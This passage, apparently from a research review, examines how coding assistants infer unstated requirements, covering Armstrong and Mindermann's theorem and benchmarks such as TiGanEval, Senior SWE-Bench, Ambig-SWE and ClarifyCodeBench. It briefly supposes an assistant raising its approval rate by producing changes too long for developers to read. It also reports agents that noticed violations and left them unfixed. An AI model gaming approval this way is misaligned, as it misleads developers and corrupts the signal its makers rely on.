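All these results assume that the observer knows the planner, an assumption Armstrong and Mindermann do not make. To see why this matters, suppose the assistant varies the length of the test suite and finds that the developer runs it when it takes up to four minutes and skips it when it takes longer. If she gives later trouble its proper weight, a test run is worth four minutes of her time. If she gives it only a fifth of that weight, a test run is worth twenty minutes. Both accounts predict the same choice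 at every length, so further trials cannot show which is right. Yet the assistant should skip a ten-minute suite on the first account and run it on the second.

Observing more of the developer's behaviour does not remove the need for assumptions. On Monday, for example, she might set up a rule that runs the full suite automatically on Friday, when she expects to be in a hurry. Most people would conclude that she regards skipping the tests as a lapse. They would be assuming that plans made calmly in advance reflect her wishes better than choices made under pressure. That assumption is reasonable, but it does not follow from her behaviour.

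An assistant may not need to choose between the accounts. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity does no harm if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. If the test suite takes three minutes, the assistant should run it whether a run is worth four minutes or twenty. Their framework compares the ambiguity left by a data source with the ambiguity a given use can tolerate, so the same records can be good enough for one decision but useless for another.

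The size of the error in the assumed planner also matters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that every usable model of human behaviour will be partly wrong, and ask whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred wants. In the example, a small error does not. If the developer gives later trouble a quarter of its proper weight instead of a fifth, a test run is worth sixteen minutes instead of twenty, and the assistant should still run a ten-minute suite. But assuming that she has no bias at all leads to the wrong decision. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of behaviour caused large errors that shrank as the models improved. This is encouraging, because it means engineers can make progress without a perfect theory of human error.

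In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person can actively help the machine learn what she wants. Even then, according to *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), the reward function remains ambiguous if the two share only one task.

### What people say, and what they assume about each other

A developer can also tell her assistant, "Sorry, I keep forgetting to run the tests." A colleague who heard this would stop thinking that she skips them because she prefers to work fast. Formally, though, her statement is another action, already included in her complete policy. A planner that makes her misreport her own wishes would fit that policy equally well.

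Language helps because listeners assume that people usually know roughly what they want and say so honestly. Such assumptions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and observation alone cannot establish them. Once a user says she wants something, the small assumption that listeners make is enough to rule out the account on which she wants nothing.

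What people say about their own values is not completely reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's statements about their values changed with the order of the questions, and other research in which people were partly blind to their own biases. A developer may also say that she values tests only because she knows her manager is reading the chat.

Evidence about how someone reaches a decision can also help. In the paper's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. These opposite wants lead to the same call, but someone who could inspect her reasoning would see whether it used the cards or his manner. Records of coding sessions sometimes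 contain similar evidence. For example, if a developer starts the test suite and cancels it after six minutes, they probably haven't forgotten about it.

Assistants may be able to learn these assumptions from text. Programmers often write about mistakes in code reviews, outage reports and apologetic commit messages. A model that predicts such writing well has to learn which actions programmers treat as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable account of a person as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, so a model that has learned those judgements has much of what their observer lacked. Barnett's observation that GPT-4 has ordinary common sense suggests that language models do learn many of these judgements.

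The theorem still holds, because the model learns from the text only what people call a mistake. The assistant's makers still have to decide that it should act on those judgements, and they do so when they choose how to train it.

A more practical weakness is that people's judgements differ. The paper cites a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Programmers likewise disagree about whether a one-line change needs a full test run. A model that has learned the majority's view may treat a developer who skips the full run as careless, even when she has good reasons.

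People nevertheless understand each other well enough to build software together without seeing each other's reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this point themselves. Their theorem applies to human observers too, so people who agree in their judgements of each other must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations.

Everyday cooperation shows that these assumptions are good enough for many tasks, especially when people quickly notice and correct misunderstandings. It is weaker evidence that people know what is good for each other, because a colleague who is wrong about that may never find out. Colleagues also talk to each other, so their success does not come from watching behaviour alone.

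### Consequences for coding assistants

The theorem shows that an assistant cannot learn what developers want from records of what they do without some assumption about how they make decisions. More records or a more capable model will not change this. An assistant's makers can easily make such an assumption without noticing. If they train it to produce whatever developers accept, and treat acceptance as proof that the developer wanted the result, they have assumed that everything developers do reflects what they want.

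On that account, nothing a developer accepts can count as a mistake, even if the assistant misled her into accepting it. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and infers from their purchases that they really like the products. Similarly, a coding assistant could raise its approval rate by producing changes so long that developers approve them without reading them.

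The theorem does not rule out assistants that infer wants well with the help of a few sound assumptions about how people in general make mistakes. The makers can build these assumptions in once, so users do not have to write them into every request. The theorem therefore gives little support to the strong claim that no model can recover what a user wants from a vague request. The irreducible uncertainty about the invoice exports has a different source, and even a perfect theory of human error would not reduce it.

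The proof is a bigger problem for an assistant that is supposed to judge what is good for a developer better than she does. An assistant can guess which columns she wants in a file without assuming anything about how rational she is. But to justify overriding her habit of skipping tests, it needs to know which of her choices are mistakes, and it cannot learn that from her behaviour alone.

Researchers could measure how well assistants have learned the assumptions people share. They could give developers time to reflect, ask them which of their recorded habits they consider mistakes, and test whether a model predicts the answers as well as close colleagues do.

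## A test where every unstated requirement can be found in the project

A coding agent may fail on a short request because the information it needed was missing or because it didn't use information it had. Liu and colleagues built the TiGanEval benchmark to separate these explanations. In each of its 64 tasks, the user leaves out requirements that the agent can work out by reading the project's files and running its code. If the benchmark works as intended, there is no irreducible uncertainty, so no agent has to fail for lack of information.

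### The payment example and outcome alignment

In the payment example, a shop owner asks an agent to "Add a retry module to pay again", unaware that, according to the logs, most of the timed-out payments went through. A module that simply resends each payment will charge many customers twice.

The agent can deliver that module and wait for the owner to report the double charges. Or it can read the logs first and write a module that checks for an earlier charge before trying again. Liu and colleagues call an agent outcome aligned if its work meets every true requirement while the user has stated only some of them. They treat each requirement rᵢ as a test that the finished project x either passes (1) or fails (0), and multiply the results:

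U(x) = r₁(x) × r₂(x) × … × rₙ(x)

A single failure makes the product zero. A retry module that does everything else right but charges customers twice is a failed delivery.

Outcome alignment is closest to informed preferences on Gabriel's list of targets. The owner has no wish about duplicate charges when she types her request, but she would certainly want to avoid them if she had read the logs. The benchmark's design rules allow only requirements that any reasonable owner would need, which excludes matters of taste. The rules also avoid most of the problem of irrational users, because we can know that a shop should charge for each order once without a theory of human error.

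### How a task works

The benchmark has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as designing a machine learning experiment or a study of some device. Every task has five true requirements. The opening instruction covers none of them in 39% of tasks, one in 50% and two in 11%.

In one software task, the owner, Marek, wants a program that checks every night whether his company's services still match their declared configuration. His message states one requirement, that settings reported in a different order don't count as a change. He doesn't mention that a problem lasting several nights should keep a single log entry, or that one that clears up and later returns should get a new entry, but records of earlier runs show both requirements.

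The agent can edit the code, replay the records, run experiments and question the user. A language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, plays the user and has only the information the user would have. If the agent asks about anything else, the simulated user says it doesn't know and tells the agent to find out from the project.

When the agent submits its work, a hidden program checks the five requirements on data that are not in the project's records. The agent never sees the score. If the work fails, the simulated user learns of one practical consequence of the most important unmet requirement and complains about it. Marek, for example, reports several open entries for the same problem. The agent can submit up to four times.

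Liu and colleagues compared three conditions. In the partial condition, the agent gets the short instruction and a prompt to treat the user's messages as evidence and investigate the project. In the literal condition, the agent gets the same instruction, but the prompt forbids it to infer anything beyond what the instruction states. In the full condition, which is the full-specification control, the agent gets the same prompt as in the partial condition and an instruction that states all five requirements, and it can submit once.

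Claude Opus 5 drafted each task in four roles. A planner chose the requirements, the user's mistaken beliefs and the evidence that would reveal each requirement. A builder wrote the complete project, then deleted everything that stated the rules outright, keeping the evidence. An auditor checked that the evidence still determined the right behaviour, and a calibrator ran agents on the task to see whether the full and partial conditions gave different results. Human experts then reviewed every task and repaired those that gave away a requirement or allowed more than one reasonable answer.

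### What the agents achieved

"Success" below is the percentage of tasks in which the agent met all five requirements, and "score" is the percentage of requirements it met. Results are for the first submission unless labeled otherwise.

| Model | Success, full | Success, partial | Success, partial, after four | Score, full | Score, partial | Score, literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 29.7 | 88.8 | 48.8 | 31.9 |
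| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 28.1 | 91.9 | 50.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 84.1 | 41.6 | 25.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 59.4 | 92.2 | 68.8 | 34.7 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 62.5 | 94.1 | 69.4 | 47.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 60.9 | 94.4 | 66.3 | 50.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 31.3 | 93.1 | 58.4 | 41.6 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 45.3 | 94.4 | 55.3 | 30.6 |

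The eight frontier models' success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the short instruction than with the full one, which stated every requirement. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 41 of the 64 tasks with the full instruction and 7 with the short one. Complaints from the user helped, but no model did as well after four attempts as it had in one attempt with the full instruction. Four small open models failed nearly every task even with the full instruction, so their results are weak evidence about their ability to infer requirements.

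Assistants told to treat the instruction as evidence of what the user wants scored 16 to 34 points higher at the first submission than those told to follow it literally. This doesn't show how much an ordinary user would gain from such a prompt, because the literal prompt forbids initiative that most assistants would normally take. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash met half of all requirements under the literal prompt, although the opening instructions cover only 14% of them. Either the model still inferred some requirements, or ordinary good programming satisfies many of them.

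The research tasks were harder in every condition. With the full instruction, the frontier models averaged 89.1% success on software and 49.0% on research. Withholding requirements also reduced their scores by a larger proportion on research, where they kept 30% to 66% of their full-instruction score, compared with 56% to 81% on software. No model completed more than 2 of the 24 research tasks at the first submission. Liu and colleagues explain that when a program breaks an unstated rule, the agent can often see the problem by running it. An experiment without a proper control still runs normally, so the agent has to notice the omission by reading the records.

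Many coding tools have a plan mode, in which the agent investigates and writes a plan before it may edit anything. This didn't clearly help any of the three models tested meet unstated requirements. Kimi K3's score fell from 68.8 to 55.3 and DeepSeek's from 66.3 to 55.0, while GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 41.6 to 45.9. Luna's gain may be due to chance, since its score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated evaluations. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the task.

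### Why success exaggerates the loss

GPT-5.6 Sol's success fell by 83% of its original value, but its score fell by 45%, from 88.8 to 48.8. Success falls faster because a task succeeds only if Sol meets all five requirements. If Sol met each one with probability 0.488, independently of the others, it would complete a task with probability 0.488⁵, or about 3%, which is about 2 tasks out of 64.

Sol completed 7 tasks, or 10.9%, so the requirements it met were concentrated in certain tasks. This is partly because it scored 64.0 on software tasks but 23.3 on research tasks. The same calculation, done separately for each kind, gives 10.7% success on software and almost none on research, or 6.7% overall, which accounts for about half of the excess over 3%. The rest presumably comes from some tasks of each kind being harder than others.

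The score also shows that the models infer quite a lot. Sol met 2.44 requirements per task on average, while the opening instruction covered 0.72. Even if Sol met every requirement the instruction covered, it must have met at least 40% of the others before receiving any complaint. The same calculation gives 32% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of the eight, and 64% for MiMo-v2.6-Pro, the strongest. Competent code will meet some of these requirements without the model having to infer them.

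The more useful measure depends on which requirement is missing. Marek could probably use a report that follows four of the five rules while he waits for the fifth. A shop owner would be better off without a retry module that meets every requirement except the one about duplicate charges.

### How the agents failed

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts in the partial condition and assigned each a main cause.

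| What went wrong | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent followed a rule of its own instead of the project's | 25 |
| The agent's own replay showed the violation, but it never fixed it | 21 |
| The agent fixed the case the user reported but not the rule behind it | 11 |
| The agent followed the user's mistaken belief despite contrary records | 10 |
| The agent never ran the test that would have settled the matter | 5 |
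| A repair broke a requirement that the work had already met | 4 |
| The agent repeated itself, ran out of space or otherwise broke down | 24 |

The first five causes are ways of mishandling evidence, and they cover 72 of the 100 attempts. Fourteen of the 24 breakdowns came from the small open models. If those models are excluded, mishandled evidence accounts for at least 68 of 82 failures.

On Marek's task, GPT-5.6 Sol met two of the five requirements at its first submission and never improved. It fixed the symptom Marek reported, but he then complained of another symptom of the same broken rule. Sol checked the work against its own interpretation, found nothing wrong and submitted the same files twice more. GPT-5.6 Luna met only one requirement at first. After Marek's first complaint, it returned to the records and adopted the project's way of identifying a problem, which also met a requirement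 he had not mentioned. It met all five by the fourth submission.

A complaint gives the agent less information than a rule does. In another task, the user reports that a network connection stayed open after a response ended. The full instruction is to close the connection exactly once, whether the response finishes, it fails, or the reader abandons it halfway. An agent that fixes only the first case will probably test only that case, so its tests will pass even though the other two remain unfixed.

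Across the frontier models, 40% of the requirements behind a complaint remained unmet after two further submissions. The same models met 84% of these unmet requirements when given the full instruction, so in most cases they could write the code but had not inferred what was required.

### A limit of the models or of the test

Since the information was in the project, the obvious conclusion is that current models are poor at using it. This supports the weak form of the present-limitation claim, that much of the gap comes from assistants failing to use evidence they had or could have found. The benchmark cannot test whether other information exists only in the user's head, because its makers excluded such cases. The same paper's analysis of 100 real sessions suggests that such cases are common.

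Agents may also recognise a requirement and leave it unmet. *TestJack* (2026), a study of how to audit coding benchmarks, suggests that this happens because training on tests does not reward behaviour the tests ignore, and because agents' standing instructions often ask for minimal changes. The prompt in TiGanEval's partial condition asks the agent to investigate instead, but it can't undo habits learned in training. Those habits could explain some of the 21 attempts in which the agent saw a violation and left it alone. If so, the remedy would be to change the training incentives rather than improve inference, though the fault would still lie with the model and not with the request.

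The drop of 53 to 67 points does not show how much short instructions lower success in ordinary work. The researchers chose how much to withhold, and their instructions leave out 86% of the requirements. The calibrator also tested for a difference between the full and partial conditions, which favours tasks where withholding information lowers success a lot. When Kim and colleagues shortened the descriptions of existing programming tasks to resemble real requests, success fell by only 6.4 points.

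A more serious weakness is that neither the paper nor its appendices report how well human programmers do with the short instructions. The expert reviewers judged that the requirements were discoverable, but they already knew the answers, which makes clues easier to see. *TestJack* notes that what a reader can infer is not directly observable.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks drawn from real projects, and estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, some because hidden tests checked for requirements that nobody could reasonably have inferred from the prompt. Suppose such requirements made 30% of TiGanEval's tasks impossible in the partial condition. An agent with Sol's programming ability and perfect inference would then complete about 45% of tasks instead of 64%. Sol completed 11%, so the impossible tasks would explain roughly a third of its drop from 64%.

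Reviewers can reduce the effect of hindsight by committing to an answer first. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), the auditor reads only what the agent could see and writes down up to three things the user might ask for next, before seeing the actual requirement. The audit also separates evidence for the general direction of a requirement from evidence for the exact behaviour the tests check. For example, Marek's records could clearly show that he needs some history of each problem, but not what should happen when a problem returns. TiGanEval's reviewers were supposed to reject such a task, and this kind of audit would show how often they missed one.

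The simulated user is less of a concern. The opening instruction is fixed, so the user can affect the first submission, where the largest losses appear, only by answering questions. For the later rounds, Liu and colleagues regenerated 30 of the user's messages five times each and found that 144 of the 150 new messages conveyed only what the user had observed. Real users may be vaguer or mention several problems at once, and they acknowledge that their simulation leaves this out.

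They also did not test any Claude model or OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra. *SWE-Clar* (2026) tests Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 on incomplete requirements, but there the agent has to ask a client for the missing information.

### Real projects and newer models

*Senior SWE-Bench* (2026) comes closer to ordinary work and covers more of the leading models. Snorkel AI, a company that makes data and benchmarks for AI, developed it with researchers at Princeton and the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The 100 tasks come from changes that experienced developers made to 12 open-source projects in February 2026 or later, after most current models' training data ends, so a model is less likely to have already seen the answer.

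The instructions resemble messages to a colleague. In one, an engineer reports that a database backlog grows for hours until someone restarts the service, mentions when the trouble seems to begin, and asks the agent to find the cause and fix it. According to Snorkel AI, the median instruction is about a third as long as a typical one in SWE-bench Pro. Unlike the shop owner in TiGanEval, the people who wrote the original changes knew what the work required. The instructions give the right goal but leave out details that a senior engineer should be able to supply.

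The tests can check three kinds of requirement:

- behaviour that the instruction asks for
- practices in the existing code that affect how the software works, such as using the project's login system instead of inventing another
- general good practice with no defensible alternative, such as not sending 20 million items in one response

The tests must not penalise arbitrary choices, such as naming a folder "stages" when the original developer named it "steps". For new features, an AI agent therefore follows a human expert's plan to write tests that fit each solution. The basic solve rate counts solutions that pass the tests. The "tasteful" rate counts only those whose code is also reasonably good and fits the project's conventions. Two language models judge this by comparing the code with the expert's solution.

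In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with a tasteful rate of 34.7%. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports that each solved 33 of the 95 tasks that counted. Together they solved 55 different tasks, but only 13 were solved by all three. On each of the other 42 tasks they solved, a short instruction was enough for one leading model but not for another, which suggests that the failing models could have done better with the same information. Luck also plays a part, though, because agents vary from one run to the next and may guess an unstated detail correctly.

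Newer models do better. The last column below shows the share of working solutions that also met the quality standard, which is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate on Snorkel AI's latest leaderboard.

| Model | Basic rate | Tasteful rate | Tasteful share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
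| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.1% | 16.8% | 41% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |

Between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, the basic rate fell slightly while the tasteful rate rose by 12 points. This suggests progress at inferring unstated requirements such as a project's conventions, which an agent can find by reading the code. But the quality standard also covers general workmanship, and the improvement has not continued steadily since.

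A higher score on the leaderboard could reflect better inference or better programming, because no version of the tasks states every requirement. The closest is a guided version of each task with extra hints. Agents solved all but about five tasks in that version, which shows that nearly all can be solved, but not how much worse each model does without the hints.

The two benchmarks also rank some models differently. GPT-5.6 Sol has a much higher tasteful rate than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Senior SWE-Bench (34.7% against 22.7%), but it does worse on TiGanEval, even with the full instruction. Different settings may contribute, since Snorkel AI ran Sol at a very high effort level and Liu and colleagues used each provider's defaults. Sol's low success on TiGanEval therefore doesn't reliably show what the strongest models can do with more time to investigate.

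Senior SWE-Bench has no human baseline either, but one of its contributors described how he did the original work behind a task. He had added multi-step evaluations to Harbor, an open-source framework for testing agents. Harbor's existing evaluations checked that their setup had worked before continuing, and each new step needed the same check. He told Snorkel AI that he missed this unstated requirement at first, and that the project's maintainer caught it in review. A human baseline for TiGanEval would therefore need to include both programmers working alone and programmers whose work a colleague reviews.

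## Whether assistants notice ambiguity and ask about it

When the project doesn't contain the answer, an assistant can still ask the user. To do this well, it has to notice that the request has more than one reading, judge whether the answer is worth the interruption, choose the right question and act on the reply. Researchers have tested these steps separately, and assistants seem to be worst at noticing the ambiguity.

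### Programs that agree with each other

A common way to detect an ambiguous request is to have a model write the program several times. *ClarifyGPT* (2023), an early example, runs the programs on the same inputs and has the model ask the user a question if the outputs differ. This works only if, when a request has two possible meanings, the model sometimes writes a program for one and sometimes for the other.

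Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, found that models often write programs that share a single wrong reading of the task. They gave three models programming exercises from public collections, in the original wording and in versions made deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Each model wrote up to ten programs per task. One exercise asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. The models' programs kept returning the largest number of any kind, but the exercise's tests check for the largest whole number.

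On the original wording of MBPP, a collection of beginners' exercises, 10% to 16% of tasks had all ten programs behaving identically and wrongly. On the altered versions, the share was 23% to 55%. The increase slightly overstates how often the models overlooked problems in the wording, because only the original program counted as correct, so a model that sensibly resolved a contradiction the other way would have failed.

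On harder contest problems, the rate was 18% to 32%, and altering the wording hardly changed it. The models were probably repeating the same programming mistake. The altered problems also kept their example inputs and outputs, which make up for some of the missing text.

In *DevIntent*, Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1. They removed requirements from the descriptions of 49 short exercises and had each model write five programs per exercise. Among programs that passed a test of the requirements still in the description, an average of 54.5% of Claude's and 63.5% of GPT-4.1's broke at least one removed requirement.

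On 45 of the 47 exercises that counted for Claude, either all five of these programs broke a removed requirement or none did. If each program had failed independently with probability 0.545, all five would have agreed on only about 7% of exercises. When the task was to return the unique elements of a list, for example, every program missed the unstated requirement to sort them. When it was to return the prime factors of a number, every program sorted them because the usual method finds the smallest factor first, so meeting the requirement took no insight into what the user wanted.

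Some of the removed requirements were impossible to guess. In one exercise, the function must swap upper and lower case and leave other characters unchanged, but a hidden test checks that it reverses any text that contains no letters. Every program was bound to fail that test, which also explains some of the all-or-nothing pattern. The failure rates therefore don't show how well the models infer reasonable wishes.

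Both studies show that agreement between samples is weak evidence that a model has understood its user. If 70 of 100 users want the same invoice format, a model that has to guess does best by always choosing that format. Ten samples from this model would agree perfectly, but 30 users would still get the wrong file. Agreement shows which interpretation the model is most likely to choose, but not how many users intended it.

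The model may have learned that some users want something else. Richter and Papadakis acknowledge that their method can't show whether a model considered other readings of a request.

Ten samples are also too few to show that a model will keep giving the same answer. If it writes a different program with probability ε each time, all ten samples agree with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, so ten identical programs rule out only values of ε above about 26% at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 identical samples. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, generating 300 samples for each of the 378 MBPP tasks would cost about $391, compared with $1.30 for one sample each.

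Disagreement between samples is still useful when it occurs. In a simulated dialogue, GPT-4.1-mini asked about differences between the programs it had generated, and another model that knew the right answer replied. Success on the ambiguous MBPP tasks rose from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% with the original wording. But in 23% of tasks, all the samples initially agreed on a wrong program, so the model never asked anything. Even when the programs differed, they could all share an error that a question about an edge case would not reveal.

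### When a question is worth asking

Suppose the assistant's best guess is right with probability p, a wrong guess costs the user L minutes of rework, and a question costs c minutes of reading, thinking and replying. The average cost of guessing is (1 − p) × L. If the user's answer always settles the matter, the cost of asking is c. The assistant should therefore ask when

(1 − p) × L > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c/L.

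If a mistake takes an hour to fix and a question takes five minutes, the assistant should ask unless it is more than about 92% sure (1 − 5/60) of what the user wants. This threshold rises with the time a mistake takes to fix. If the fix takes five minutes, a five-minute question is never worth asking. If it takes a hundred hours, because the assistant has deleted records that someone must re-enter by hand, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.9% sure.

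This rule works only if the assistant's estimate of p is accurate. Suppose it estimates that 98% of users who ask for a CSV export want format A, when the true figure is 70%. By that estimate, guessing causes an average of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 minutes of rework, less than the 5 minutes a question takes, so the assistant doesn't ask. Guessing actually causes an average of 0.3 × 60 = 18 minutes of rework.

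The assistant followed the rule correctly but overestimated how likely its guess was to be right. Telling it to be more careful may not help, since by its own estimate it already is. Its makers would have to compare its stated confidence with how often its guesses are right, and correct for the difference. Estimating confidence from agreement between samples would make the error worse, because ten identical programs would produce an estimate close to certainty.

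### Asking about an incomplete bug report

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether an agent working in existing software projects notices ambiguity, asks about it and uses the answers. They took 500 reports of real problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark whose human reviewers had judged the descriptions sufficient. GPT-4o wrote a vague summary of each report, and the agent got either the summary or the full report. GPT-4o also played the user and could answer the agent's questions from the full report.

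To test whether the agents would notice ambiguity, they were told, with varying amounts of encouragement, that they could ask questions. An ideal agent would always ask when given a summary and never when given a full report.

| Model | Summaries it did not ask about, neutral prompt | Same, strong encouragement | Full reports it asked about, neutral prompt | Same, strong encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
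| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 10% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 66% | 0% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 94% | 30% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 6% | 46% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Encouraging the models to ask questions made Llama ask about nearly everything, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved at both parts of the task. These models are now old, but the test was also easier than ordinary work. Its summaries left out more technical detail than naturally vague reports do, so an agent could have done well just by asking whenever a report was short.

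To test whether agents could use the answers, the researchers required them to ask questions. This raised success rates by up to 74% compared with working from the summary alone. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded 89% as often as it did when given the full report, and Llama 54% as often. Without the requirement, agents would gain less, because most would not ask.

The agents also asked different kinds of questions. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first, then asked roughly four questions per task, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder asked six questions straight away, some of which it could have answered by reading the code, and got about as much information as Claude. DeepSeek-V2 asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug often wouldn't know.

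Qwen 3 Coder sometimes asked which files to change, then searched the project for them even after being told. It solved 52% of the problems where it had this information and 55% of the others. The difference may be due to which problems it asked about, but the searches show that an agent can get an answer and still not use it.

### Which questions to ask

In *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) directly measured the quality of models' questions. They deleted one to three pieces of information from each of 419 contest problems. One resulting task is to compute "the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. For every deletion, annotators wrote a key question and its answer. At each turn, the model had to either ask one question or write the program.

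The main score, called TKQR, gives more credit for key questions that come early. The model earns 1 / log₂(i + 1) for question i if it is a new key question, and 0 otherwise. The total is divided by the most the model could have earned with that number of questions, which gives a score between 0 and 1. With two key questions to find, a model that asks an irrelevant question and then a key one earns 0.63 out of a possible 1.63, for a score of 0.39. If it asks them in the opposite order, it scores 0.61.

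A model that asks one of the two key questions and then stops still gets a perfect score of 1, because the best possible score counts only the questions it asked. The score therefore measures how well a model chooses its questions, but not whether it asks enough. A second measure penalises asking too many or too few.

No model scored above 0.30. The tasks needed 1.65 questions on average, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash asked 2.22, but many were about the wrong things. On tasks with two deletions, the best model found both in 8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score stayed at 0.12 when it reasoned at length before answering. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the problems when given the complete description, but 41.1% when it had to ask for what was missing.

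Parts of the benchmark are unfair to the models. If a model asks a sensible question that isn't on the annotators' list, it is told that nothing is ambiguous there, which may also discourage further questions. One of the paper's examples also isn't really ambiguous. The task asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given text, and the annotators deleted only a worked example. A model that produced a longer palindrome had broken a stated requirement, so it hardly needed to ask a clarifying question.

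The same model can look much better when it is expected to ask questions. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) removed goals or technical conditions from 750 problems, or replaced precise terms with vague ones, and scored each agent's first reply by the questions it contained. Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions covered 85% of what an expert thought the agent needed to find out about the user's goal.

The deletions may have been easier to spot than those in ClarifyCodeBench, and an agent could ask several questions at once. Still, the contrast suggests that models are better at coming up with a good question than at choosing to ask one instead of writing code.

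In *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers developed a method that makes this decision less dependent on the model's confidence. The model first lists as many candidate questions as it can and discards those that are irrelevant or that the instruction already answers. For each remaining question, it writes two plausible answers and three programs for each answer, then runs all six programs on the same set of at least seven inputs.

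The method keeps a question only if its two answers lead to different results. On at least one input, two of the three programs for one answer must agree on an output, and two of the three for the other answer must agree on a different one. This majority rule prevents a bug in a single program from looking like a difference in meaning.

In Lahiri's example of removing duplicates from a list, programs written for the two readings return different lists, so the method keeps the question of which reading the user wants. It drops a question about the name of a variable inside the function, because the name doesn't change the output. The method makes the model write a program for each reading, whereas ordinary sampling might produce only one and never reveal the other reading.

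Finally, the model chooses one question at a time, taking earlier answers into account, up to a limit of five. Tests on ClarifyCodeBench, with 80 complete tasks added, gave these averages for four models:

| Method | Questions that were key questions | Key questions found |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides whether to ask | 41.6% | 19.3% |
| ClarifyGPT | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| CONTRA | 45.4% | 38.0% |

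CONTRA found about twice as many of the key questions as the models did by themselves, and a slightly larger share of its questions were useful. But it still missed 62% of the key questions. The problem persists in newer models. When GPT-5.5 decided for itself, it asked good questions but found only 15% of those it needed.

Running the programs helped less than choosing each question based on earlier answers. With GPT-5-mini, not running the programs reduced the share of useful questions from 36% to 28%, but raised the share of key questions found from 35% to 39%. When questions were not based on earlier answers, only 21% were useful.

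The check also does not measure how likely each answer is. Two answers may lead to different programs, but if 99 users in 100 would give the same one, asking is usually a waste of time. An assistant would need to combine the check with a reliable estimate of p. Running small programs on a few inputs also would not reveal every important difference, such as which employees may download the invoices.

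### Commissions from paying clients

*SWE-Clar* tests newer models on larger projects. Researchers at two universities and the freelancing website Upwork built 100 tasks from real software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent gets an incomplete request and some files, and decides when to stop questioning a simulated client. It must then write the software without further help.

The agent also answers questions about what the client wants, in a separate run that starts from the same conversation. There are 512 questions, about five per task. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Because the two runs are separate, the questions can't give the programming agent hints.

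GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% of tasks with a clarification score of 87.5%. Claude Opus 5 completed 63% and scored 84.0%, and the weakest model completed 39%. Although Astra met 88.5% of the individual requirements, a task counts as complete only if the software passes every test.

The agents have instructions to ask about anything critical, so these results don't show whether they would have noticed the gaps unprompted. Also, the clarification score measures what an agent understood after the conversation, including what it worked out from the files, rather than how good its questions were.

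The researchers tested how much the conversation helped by giving two cheaper models the same tasks with no client, with the usual client, and with all the requirements written down.

| Model | Information available | Tasks completed | Clarification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No client | 6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Client to question | 49% | 71.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | All requirements | 75% | 93.1% |
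| GLM-5.3 Flash | No client | 5% | 35.1% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Client to question | 39% | 73.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | All requirements | 71% | 96.2% |

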